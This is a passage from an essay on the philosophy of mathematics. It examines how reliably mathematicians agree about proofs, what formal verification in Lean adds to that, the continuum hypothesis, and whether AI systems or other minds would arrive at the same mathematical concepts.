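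The meaning of the statement is awkward for strict formalists. Landsman and Singh think that informal mathematics lacks rigour, but only an informal judgement can establish that Mathlib's statement is the one Riemann had in mind. They could reply that this affects only which game people are playing. Buzzard's faulty version of Fermat's theorem can still be refuted, even though nobody wanted to know about it. For a Platonist, Mathlib's zeta function and Riemann's are different functions, since Mathlib's has a value at 1 and Riemann's doesn't. The Lean theorem is about Riemann's function only because the two agree everywhere else. Social constructivists can point out that Buzzard and Ellenberg found the problem at 1 through public criticism. But expert agreement didn't make the value there nonzero, and Loeffler and Stoll had to calculate it.

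Formalists trust that Lean's logic is consistent mainly because nobody has found a contradiction in it or in the corresponding set theory. Platonists can add that true axioms can't contradict one another, but then they have to believe that the axioms about inaccessible cardinals are true. Social constructivists will say that mathematicians have built up this confidence through long use. They also have to allow that a single derivation of a contradiction could destroy it, however many people agreed beforehand, as Russell's destroyed confidence in Frege's system.

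All three can treat trust in the computers as trust in physical equipment. A stray electrical fault could make one machine accept a bad step. But dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof and produced the same exported file, and several different programs then accepted it. An accidental fault is very unlikely to have affected all of these runs in the same way.

The Collatz episode shows that the rules of Lean can't simply be whatever its kernel does, because everyone concluded that the kernel was wrong to accept Kumar's proof. A formalist will say that the proof broke the rules of Lean's type theory, which people had written down separately from the program. A Platonist will add that a contradiction can't be true of anything. A social constructivist can say that the developers' shared understanding of the rules took precedence over the kernel's result, although the developers didn't have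 to negotiate once Gopinathan had shown them a proof of a contradiction.

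## How reliable agreement among mathematicians is

Lean's developers could agree quickly about the Collatz bug because the proof that exposed it was short. Mathematicians usually have to agree about much longer arguments. Social constructivists think this agreement turns an argument into knowledge, while their critics think mathematicians agree because they can see what is true. Both sides assume that mathematicians judge proofs well and in much the same way. Researchers have tested this assumption by showing many mathematicians the same proof, and formal proofs now make it possible to test results that mathematicians accepted long ago.

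### Judging the same short proof

Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians whether a purported proof in undergraduate calculus was valid. The mathematicians disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. Most of those who accepted it did not change their judgement even after reading an objection other mathematicians had raised.

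Calculus has many arguments that could divide readers in this way. For example:

1. If k is any number except −1, the area under the curve y = xᵏ between x = 1 and x = 2 is (2^(k+1) − 1)/(k + 1).
2. As k approaches −1, the curve approaches y = 1/x, and the formula approaches ln 2, which is about 0.6931. (When k is −0.999, it gives 0.6934.)
3. So the area under y = 1/x between 1 and 2 is ln 2.

The conclusion is right, but line 3 assumes that when curves approach a limit, the areas under them approach the area under the limit, which isn't always true. A triangular spike with its base from 0 to 1/n and a height of 2n has area 1 for every n, but its height at any fixed point eventually becomes 0 as n grows, so the limit has area 0. Nothing like this happens with xᵏ, and a sentence or two would explain why. Readers could agree about all the mathematics and still disagree about whether to call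 the argument a proof, because one might think the author left out something routine and another might think it was the only difficult step.

In 2019 Keith Weber and Jennifer Czocher asked 94 mathematicians whether five arguments qualified as proofs. There was strong agreement that the typical ones, which used standard methods, were valid. The mathematicians disagreed about an argument that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, but they regarded both as unusual and knew that colleagues might judge them differently. So the disagreement in the earlier experiment may have come from a borderline argument rather than a general lack of shared standards. Neither experiment measured how often mathematicians miss a mistake in a long paper.

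Readers may also judge the author along with the argument. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof* reports interviews in which nine mathematicians evaluated six arguments, attributed either to other mathematicians or to undergraduates. They evaluated the same argument differently depending on its supposed author. This can be reasonable, since a colleague who skips a step probably knows how to fill it in, and a student may not. But it means that a trusted author's mistakes get less attention. It also gives readers no good way to judge a skipped step in a language model's proof, because the model may write like an expert whether or not it could fill the gap.

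Mathematicians sometimes agree more than one might expect about how well a proof explains its theorem. In *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues asked 38 mathematicians to compare several proofs of one proposition and found extremely high agreement about which explained it best. But *As Thurston Says* describes a survey in which Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein asked 112 mathematicians how well twenty adjectives described a single proof. The respondents fell into three groups. One rated the proof highly for beauty and precision, and another rated it low on everything. Neither field nor career stage explained the difference. It may be easier to say which of two proofs explains more than to rate one proof on its own.

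### The 99 per cent verdict

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres fills a larger share of space than the way greengrocers stack oranges, which fills about 74 per cent. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that used a computer to check many cases. According to Riehl's *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?*, a panel of 12 referees worked on it for four years, then reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct but could not check all the computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* published it in 2005. The full version had 339 pages and about 3 gigabytes of computer files.

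Mathematicians build on one another's results, so even a 1 per cent doubt about each result can matter. If a theorem relied on 100 results that each had an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be about 37 per cent.

Hales responded by starting a project to produce a formal proof, which he expected to take about 20 years of work. Eleven years later, he and 21 co-authors had completed one and checked it with the proof assistants Isabelle and HOL Light. The referees had been right about the theorem, but this doesn't confirm their figure of 99 per cent, because a panel that was right only four times in five would probably have been right about it too.

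### Fifteen thousand pages

The classification of finite simple groups is a harder test, because no panel could have refereed it as a whole. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. In 1983 Daniel Gorenstein, who led the effort, declared it complete. He believed that a colleague had dealt with one class of groups, called quasithin, but the colleague's manuscript was unfinished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published the missing part, more than 1,200 pages long, in 2004. In the meantime, many mathematicians had used the classification as an established theorem.

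Axiom Math released its formal proof in October 2026, after dozens of AI agents directed by the company's staff had worked on it for 24 days. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the work exposed many problems in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as typographical errors, mistakes in tables and conditions an author forgot to state. Axiom counted 34 "noteworthy deviations" that it had to resolve, or about one for every 440 pages.

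The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the main steps in the classification. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues say in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they found an issue in a published argument for it and took another route. Cook (2026) says more bluntly in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true.

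If one of the mistakes had hidden an extra simple group, Lean would have rejected any proof that the experts' list was complete. Axiom's success is therefore strong evidence that the list is correct, as long as the formal definitions are right. It is weaker evidence about accepted theorems in general, because people choose to formalize famous results that many others have used and checked. People also announce successful formalizations more readily than failures, and a failed attempt often looks like an unfinished one.

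### What seminars can miss

Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, described in 2014 how mistakes in his own published work had gone unnoticed. While lecturing in 1999 and 2000, he found that the proof of a key lemma in one of his papers was wrong and that the lemma could not be saved as stated. Several groups of mathematicians had studied the paper in seminars since 1993 and used it in their own work without finding the mistake. He then proved a weaker and more complicated lemma that was enough for every application.

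In 1998 Carlos Simpson argued that a theorem Voevodsky had published with Mikhail Kapranov could not be true. Simpson couldn't say where their proof went wrong, so it was unclear whether he or they had made the mistake. Voevodsky remained sure that the theorem was right until 2013, when he accepted that it was false.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis expected that teaching and using a result would expose any serious error. Riehl quotes Voevodsky's explanation of why this sometimes fails, which is that a technical argument by a trusted author that resembles correct arguments "is hardly ever checked in detail". Riehl also quotes Peter Scholze, who said that many groups had studied his theory of condensed mathematics but, as far as he knew, all had stopped before one difficult proof.

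The number of readers is therefore a poor guide to how well they have checked a proof. Suppose each of ten readers has an even chance of noticing a mistake. If they all check the proof independently, the chance that everyone misses it is less than one in a thousand. If one reader checks the proof and the other nine trust that reader, the chance is one in two. Weber and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos found in 2011 that mathematicians sometimes rely on the authority of others who have read a published proof. This saves a lot of work, but it makes agreement weaker evidence that the proof is correct.

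### Twenty-eight thousand papers

The best evidence about ordinary papers may come from a collection that Google DeepMind released in December 2026. Its model Gemini 4 wrote Lean versions of 27,939 papers in mathematics and computer science, mostly from 2020 or later. *DeepMind turned 28,000 papers into code* (Noles, 2026) reports that 1,109 of them have a section headed "Refuted Key Results", or 2.1 per cent of the mathematics papers and 5.9 per cent of the computer science papers.

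These percentages are not error rates. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026) explains that a mismatch can arise because the model mistranslated the paper or the author relied on a convention or assumption that specialists take for granted. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* warns that people still need to check whether the formal statements match the originals. The count could also be too low, because the formal versions treat some results from the literature as extra axioms, and a model may repair a faulty proof while translating it. A real estimate would require specialists to examine random samples of flagged and unflagged papers.

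Zeilberger (2026) confirms that the formalization of a 2018 paper of his revealed a faulty step in the proof of one lemma, along with an easy fix. Both were obvious to him once he looked. He suspects that the referees missed the error because they believed the lemma, which was true, and read the passage a little too quickly.

Mathematicians can be unreliable judges of individual steps and still reach true conclusions, perhaps partly because experts often have reasons to believe a statement apart from its proof. They may have tried special cases, or know that similar statements hold, or have used the result without running into trouble. These reasons help protect the literature against false theorems, but they make readers less likely to notice a bad proof of a true theorem.

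### When agreement doesn't form

In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, over 500 pages in all, in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture. The conjecture is about whole numbers a, b and c with no common factor, where a + b = c. In 3 + 125 = 128, for example, the only primes that divide any of the numbers are 2, 3 and 5, whose product is 30. It is unusual for c to be so much larger than this product. The conjecture is that if we raise the product to any fixed power above 1, such as 1.01, then c exceeds the result in only finitely many cases.

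Few people could follow Mochizuki's papers, which introduced a lot of new terminology. In 2018 Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week discussing them with him in Kyoto. Scholze and Stix concluded that the proof of one crucial statement, Corollary 3.12 in the third paper, had a gap that small changes could not fix. Mochizuki replied that they had wrongly treated different copies of certain objects as the same. In 2020 his own institute's journal accepted the papers. He was its chief editor but had stepped aside from the decision. Most number theorists elsewhere remained unconvinced. Kirti Joshi of the University of Arizona later proposed a different way to complete the argument, which both Mochizuki and Scholze rejected.

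By 2025 Mochizuki himself was recommending formalization in Lean as a way to separate the mathematical question from its social and political side. A formal proof of the abc conjecture that followed his argument would show that the argument can be made to work. A failed attempt would be less conclusive, since each side could blame the people who wrote the code. But Lean requires its users to state exactly when they are treating two objects as the same, which is what the two sides disagree about, so even a failed attempt might help them agree on which line is in dispute.

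The dispute is awkward for people who say that a theorem is whatever the community accepts, because the papers have passed peer review and a small group of specialists accepts them. Someone with this view could say that the result is knowledge in Kyoto and not in Bonn, where Scholze works, but Mochizuki and Scholze would both reject that description. Each thinks the other is wrong about whether the corollary follows, and neither thinks that more supporters would settle the matter.

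### Nine hundred and forty pages

On the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, which claimed to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis without help from AI. Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, said that the number theorist Brian Conrad had been studying it closely for months and it was "so far looking good". The plan had been for Masullo to spend a year at Stanford polishing the draft and for more people to read it before any announcement.

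About eight hours later, Torres recounts, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of different AI models. According to IANS (2026), Vakil said these problems would have to be resolved before anyone could accept the proof. Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Conrad describing the manuscript as "undergoing major revision".

The review had not finished and Conrad had already asked for extensive changes, so this wasn't a failure of peer review. But it shows how quickly readers with AI models can now find possible problems in a proof that would take a specialist months to read. The models did not check the proof formally, so their objections could also be wrong, and people had to decide which were serious. Those who trusted Lean had no reason to doubt the Riemann hypothesis, but they could not tell from that whether Masullo's argument worked.

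### Do mathematicians track the truth?

Critics of social constructivism can point out that the most famous accepted theorems have survived every formal check so far. Computers have confirmed the four colour theorem, Kepler's conjecture, Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups. Lean's kernel checks a proof without any information about whether mathematicians accept the theorem. If their agreement depended on nothing outside itself, it would be surprising for the kernel to keep accepting the same theorems.

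A constructivist might reply that people designed Lean to accept the kinds of argument mathematicians already used. That explains why Lean and mathematicians share standards, but not why mathematicians were right about what follows from those standards across 15,000 pages that none of them had checked as a whole.

A better reply is that mathematicians partly decide what counts as surviving. They say that the classification survived, although filling a gap in its published proof took over 1,200 pages and Axiom had to replace another part of the argument. They could have said that the theorem had no proof until 2004, or even until 2026. No formal rule determines when a repair is large enough to count as a new proof. Similarly, Axiom, not Lean, judged 34 of the problems to be noteworthy, and other mathematicians have to decide whether Zeilberger's lemma had a proof with a slip in it or no proof.

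These decisions affect who gets credit and which papers people feel free to cite, but they don't determine whether a mistake can be repaired. Voevodsky was a respected mathematician, and others trusted both of the papers in which he made mistakes. In one case he found a weaker lemma that was sufficient, but in the other the theorem was false. Mathematicians could not have worked out which mistake was repairable from how widely the papers had been accepted.

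Agreement among mathematicians is good evidence that a well-used theorem is true, and weaker evidence that every step of its published proof is correct. The evidence is weaker still for a new paper that few people have read. Shared confidence in an unproved conjecture is a separate case, and it can be wrong. Many experts expected Keller's and Erdős's conjectures to be true before they were disproved.

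### What is left for referees

Referees have traditionally judged whether a paper is correct, whether it is new and interesting, and whether other people will be able to follow it. As formal proofs become easier to produce, computers can take over most of the checking for correctness, which seems to be the task referees do least reliably. Referees still have to read the definitions and the main statement. If the paper also has a prose proof, they have to compare it with the code, since Bastounis and colleagues showed that a valid formal proof can accompany a faulty written one.

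A formal check can also determine whether experts read a paper at all. Number theorists receive many false proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and usually judge from the first page or two whether to keep reading. Alpöge published a short note with the Riemann proof, and one specialist told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that it "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that the Lean formalization was the only reason to take it seriously.

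Riehl, who edits a journal in a field with long and technical papers, proposes that nobody should count an AI-generated text as a proof unless it comes with a formalization of every definition, theorem and proof, a proof assistant has accepted the formalization, and human experts have vetted both the text and the formalization. By this standard, the Riemann proof was not yet a proof when Lean's maintainers certified it, because it had no text to vet. The unit distance disproof would also have failed in May, when nine mathematicians had checked the text but nobody had formalized it. The proposal seems too strict as an account of what a proof is, since those nine mathematicians had as good a proof as most journals ever publish. It makes more sense as a rule for editors, who can't find nine experts for every submission.

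One reason for treating AI systems differently is that referees have never been the only protection against errors. Riehl points out that human mathematicians are careful about claiming to have a proof. An author who publishes a false one will be embarrassed, and may have to answer questions about it for years. The mathematician David Holmes told Quanta Magazine that authors have traditionally had the idea, written the text and taken responsibility for the result, and that a language model can't do all three. Hexagon, a new website for mathematical preprints, therefore requires a person to take responsibility for each paper. That person must also state how much of the text an AI wrote and how much of the paper they understand.

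## Whether other minds would arrive at the same mathematics

Mathematicians who agree about a proof have usually had similar training, so their agreement doesn't show what people with different training, or a different kind of mind, would accept. Platonists expect independent inquirers to agree. As Scientific American puts the argument, people from different times and cultures accept the same mathematical facts because they all refer to the same fixed objects. Social constructivists expect different communities to develop different concepts, because they think concepts come from a community's needs and habits. Formalists expect agreement only among those who use the same rules.

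Landsman and Singh quote the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who called the permanence of mathematical items across civilizations "an extraordinary phenomenon for which there is no easy explanation". Following the philosopher Edmund Husserl, they trace it to idealization and communication. For example, people turn many drawings of circles into one ideal circle, then pass it on in writing. This account explains agreement within a tradition better than agreement between traditions that had no contact.

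### Same rules, different theorems

If two minds use the same consistent axioms and rules, neither can prove what the other refutes, but they may have no interesting theorems in common. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, show how quickly the possibilities multiply. If you start with 10 statements, join every pair with "and", and then do the same to the results, you get about 100 statements after one round, 10,000 after two and 10³² after five. All of them are provable if the first 10 were, and nearly all are worthless. Two minds could therefore explore the consequences of the same axioms for ever without proving any of the same theorems. It remains open whether they would ask the same questions, define the same concepts, or even choose the same axioms.

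### The continuum hypothesis

Georg Cantor compared infinite sets by pairing off their members. The whole numbers pair off with the even numbers (1 with 2, 2 with 4, and so on), so the two sets have the same size. The real numbers, which include all infinite decimals, form a larger set. Given any list of decimals, one can write down a decimal that differs from the first in its first place, from the second in its second place, and so on, so no list contains them all. The continuum hypothesis is that no set has a size between these two, which would mean that every infinite set of real numbers pairs off either with the whole numbers or with all the real numbers.

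The continuum hypothesis says that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. The standard axioms, ZFC, neither prove nor refute it, provided they are consistent. To show that axioms don't prove a statement, mathematicians can describe a model in which the axioms hold and the statement fails. Euclid's parallel postulate, for example, fails in the hyperbolic plane, although his other axioms hold there. In 1938 Gödel showed how to shrink a model of set theory by keeping only sets that can be defined in stages from earlier ones. The smaller model satisfies all the axioms and has few enough real numbers for the continuum hypothesis to hold, so ZFC can't refute it. In 1963 Paul Cohen invented forcing, a method for enlarging a model. He added so many real numbers that some sets were between the whole numbers and the reals in size, so ZFC can't prove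 the hypothesis either.

Gödel still thought the continuum hypothesis was either true or false. He took its independence to show only that the axioms describe sets incompletely, and he thought mathematicians should look for better ones, which they might recognize by their consequences even if they weren't obvious. Arithmetic has a precedent in Goodstein's theorem, which says that certain sequences of whole numbers always come down to zero, though they grow enormously at first. Peano arithmetic can't prove the theorem but set theory can, and most mathematicians regard it as true. But no new axiom has settled the continuum hypothesis in a way that most set theorists accept, and even the inaccessible cardinals in Lean's logic leave it open.

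In *The set-theoretic multiverse*, Hamkins (2011) argues that there are many concepts of set, each with its own universe, and that the continuum hypothesis holds in some universes and fails in others. Set theorists can use forcing to move from any universe to a larger one where the hypothesis holds, and from there to one where it fails. Hamkins (2012) therefore calls it a switch in *Is the dream solution to the continuum hypothesis attainable?* On this view, the answer is the detailed knowledge mathematicians already have of how the hypothesis behaves across the universes. This is still a kind of Platonism because, as *Formalism 25* (2025) points out, Hamkins is a realist about these universes and gives up only the idea that there is just one.

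The "dream solution" would be a new axiom that everyone found obviously true and that settled the continuum hypothesis. Hamkins thinks this can't happen, because set theorists have too much experience of both universes where the hypothesis holds and universes where it fails to find an axiom obvious if it ruled out either kind. According to *Hierarchical Multiverse of Sets* (2023), Koellner replies that set theorists never had such a dream. Gödel, at least, didn't need an axiom to be obvious, because he allowed that one could be accepted for being fruitful. Hamkins's argument is weaker against an axiom accepted for that reason.

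A formalist can say that the hypothesis follows from some axioms and its negation from others, and that there is nothing more to find out. This view differs from Hamkins's mainly in denying that the universes exist.

Gödel would expect able inquirers anywhere to settle eventually on one answer to the continuum hypothesis, while Hamkins would expect them to discover that they can make it true or false by moving between models of set theory. Disagreement over the hypothesis wouldn't spread to arithmetic, because adding either it or its negation to ZFC yields no new theorems about whole numbers. Two civilizations that otherwise shared our axioms could make opposite choices here and still agree about the Riemann hypothesis.

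An AI system, however powerful, can't settle the matter by deriving more consequences from ZFC. But it could try thousands of candidate axioms, search for contradictions, and report which axioms settled the most open questions or shortened the most proofs. People might need decades to gather that much evidence about which axioms are fruitful. Hamkins could still reply that the system had found an unusually interesting universe of sets rather than the true one.

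### Independent discoveries

Different human traditions have found some of the same mathematical results. Mathematicians in ancient Babylonia, India and China all knew how the sides of a right-angled triangle are related, although historians can't always rule out contact. There is stronger evidence of independent discovery in the work of Seki Takakazu in Japan and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland. Each found the sequence of numbers that generates the formulas for sums of squares, cubes and higher powers, such as 1² + 2² + … + n² = n³/3 + n²/2 + n/6. Their accounts were published posthumously in 1712 and 1713, when Japan had very little contact with Europe.

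Seki and Bernoulli built on different traditions, but both traditions had whole numbers, multiplication and powers. Once both men asked about sums of powers, any correct answers had to agree. It is more striking that they asked the same question. A Platonist may say the question was there to be found, while a constructivist may say both men asked it because all people have similar brains and need to count and measure.

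AI companies have also recently made the same discoveries at about the same time. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. On 23 November, both released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). VP ≠ VNP means that no method using only a modest number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a table of numbers, when the table is large.

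These coincidences are weak evidence about other minds. People had posed both problems years or decades earlier, and both companies' models learned from much the same human mathematics. The results may have come at similar times only because the models had reached similar levels of ability, or because one company hurried to match the other. Two correct systems also could not have given opposite answers.

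### Systems that set their own problems

A better test would use a system that has not been trained on human mathematics. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes one called Minimo, a language model that starts with random settings and receives only the axioms of elementary logic, arithmetic or group theory (the study of systems with a multiplication that can be undone). In each of five rounds, it proposed 200 conjectures, tried to prove them, and learned from the results to propose statements that were hard but that it could still prove. It also learned from failed attempts, since an attempt to prove that 2 + 1 = 0 might produce a proof that 2 + 1 = 3.

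The longest proofs the system found for its own conjectures grew from 4 steps to 9 in group theory and from 4 to 7 in arithmetic. It also became better at proving theorems from a logic textbook and an educational game, although it had never trained on them. Only the final version could prove that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1 for all whole numbers n and m.

This shows that a system can reach some familiar truths from axioms alone, but people chose the axioms and asked it to prove those theorems. Its own conjectures were different. The group theory conjecture that needed the longest proof in the last round was that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))). Here e is the element that, like the number 1, leaves anything multiplied by it unchanged, so both sides equal e. Poesia and colleagues explain that Minimo can't add definitions or reuse its theorems, so it mostly makes conjectures harder by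 making them longer.

Any mind with limited memory would need definitions to get much further. Barkeshli and colleagues report that the longest proof in Mathlib, at about 600 lines, would grow by a factor of more than 10¹⁰⁰ if someone wrote it out in Lean's most basic terms. Different minds would therefore share a reason to look for definitions that shorten proofs, and they might find the same ones. But a great many definitions could shorten proofs, and Barkeshli and colleagues expect different reasoners to find different ones useful. They compare mathematics to evolution, in which natural laws limit the possible outcomes and chance affects which of them occur.

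*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes FERMAT, an environment in which a program can make definitions. For example, the program can turn "x times z is y" into "there is some z for which x times z is y", which means that x divides y. Starting with only zero, the next-number operation and equality, the program developed addition, multiplication, divisibility and the number of divisors. When it started with more arithmetic, it reached powers and prime numbers.

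A language model wrote the rules for judging which concepts were interesting, and the researchers selected the rules that led to the most matches with 180 items from a number theory textbook. The resulting agreement with human mathematics is therefore not independent evidence for Platonism, although a Platonist would predict it. Even with this selection, the best rules found only about 10 of the 180 items per run from the smallest starting point, compared with about 5 for random choices.

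*Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) revisits Euler's formula for polyhedra. The researchers gave a small system data about triangulated spheres and tori (ring-shaped surfaces), along with some standard quantities from linear algebra. One part of the system proposed formulas, another changed which surfaces the first could use, and the system earned its largest reward for a formula it could prove. It found a statement linking V − E + F (vertices minus edges plus faces) to a measure of the surface's holes. That measure appeared in 5.7 per cent of the system's statements, but in only 3.2 per cent when the researchers removed the reward for provability. This supports Lakatos's idea that attempts at proof help to produce concepts. However, the researchers had supplied the quantities the system needed, so its task was much easier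 than the one Euler's successors faced.

They also gave the data to large language models as rows of unlabelled numbers. One row describes a surface with 315 corners, 939 edges and 626 triangles. Since 315 − 939 + 626 = 2, it is a sphere. Another row has the same numbers of edges and triangles but 313 corners, which gives 0, so it is a torus. Without an explicit hint about shape, Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the topology in 12 of 60 attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra in none, although the training of both had covered these ideas. Even with the hint, Astra typically answered that the rows lie on two parallel lines, which is true and separates the spheres from the tori but doesn't mention surfaces. Other models interpreted the same rows in terms of number theory. So minds can agree about every number in a table and still organize it with different concepts, though a single reply to a puzzle is weak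 evidence of what a mind would arrive at after years of developing a theory.

### Comparing artificial communities

The communities of AI systems that Hadari and Koberda propose would have time for that longer development. Each would work in isolation, and experimenters would vary what the communities learn from, how their memory works and what reasoning they may use. A modest first experiment could have three communities study finite graphs, which are networks of points and lines. One would have to keep a record of examples and conjectures, a second could choose whether to keep one, and the third would mainly search for proofs. Other communities could learn only from mathematics written before a certain date. Experimenters would have to train these from scratch, because later mathematics would still influence an existing model told to forget it.

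Hadari and Koberda call a concept an attractor if it keeps reappearing under very different conditions. The idea of a group might be one. A concept is contingent if some communities use it to reach a goal that others reach without it. Hadari and Koberda suggest that even functions might be contingent.

It would be hard to tell which concepts different kinds of minds would all arrive at. A concept might recur only because the communities had similar designs or training data, or seem to be missing because nobody recognized it in an unfamiliar form. Hadari and Koberda would therefore record some comparisons as unresolved.

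They also require a good translation between two communities to preserve which statements follow from which, and this builds agreement about consequences into the comparison. If a community wrote that 68 + 57 = 5, the experimenters would conclude that its "+" didn't mean addition, not that it had discovered a different truth about addition. The experiment could therefore reveal different concepts much more easily than conflicting truths.

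If communities with unrelated training and designs kept inventing primes and groups, it would be hard to argue that these concepts reflect human culture. Platonists would welcome the result, but it wouldn't show that abstract objects exist, because limited memory might push every community towards the same shortcuts. If successful communities instead used concepts with no human counterpart, constructivists would be right that ours are not inevitable. Platonists could reply that the communities were exploring another part of the same mathematical realm.

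The most revealing evidence might be which axioms other minds accept. If isolated communities independently invented set theory and nearly all came to accept axioms that settled the continuum hypothesis in the same way, that would be some evidence for Gödel's view over Hamkins's. If they came to treat the hypothesis as true in some universes of sets and false in others, the evidence would favour Hamkins. A formalist could accept either result, since formalism doesn't predict which rules other minds will choose.
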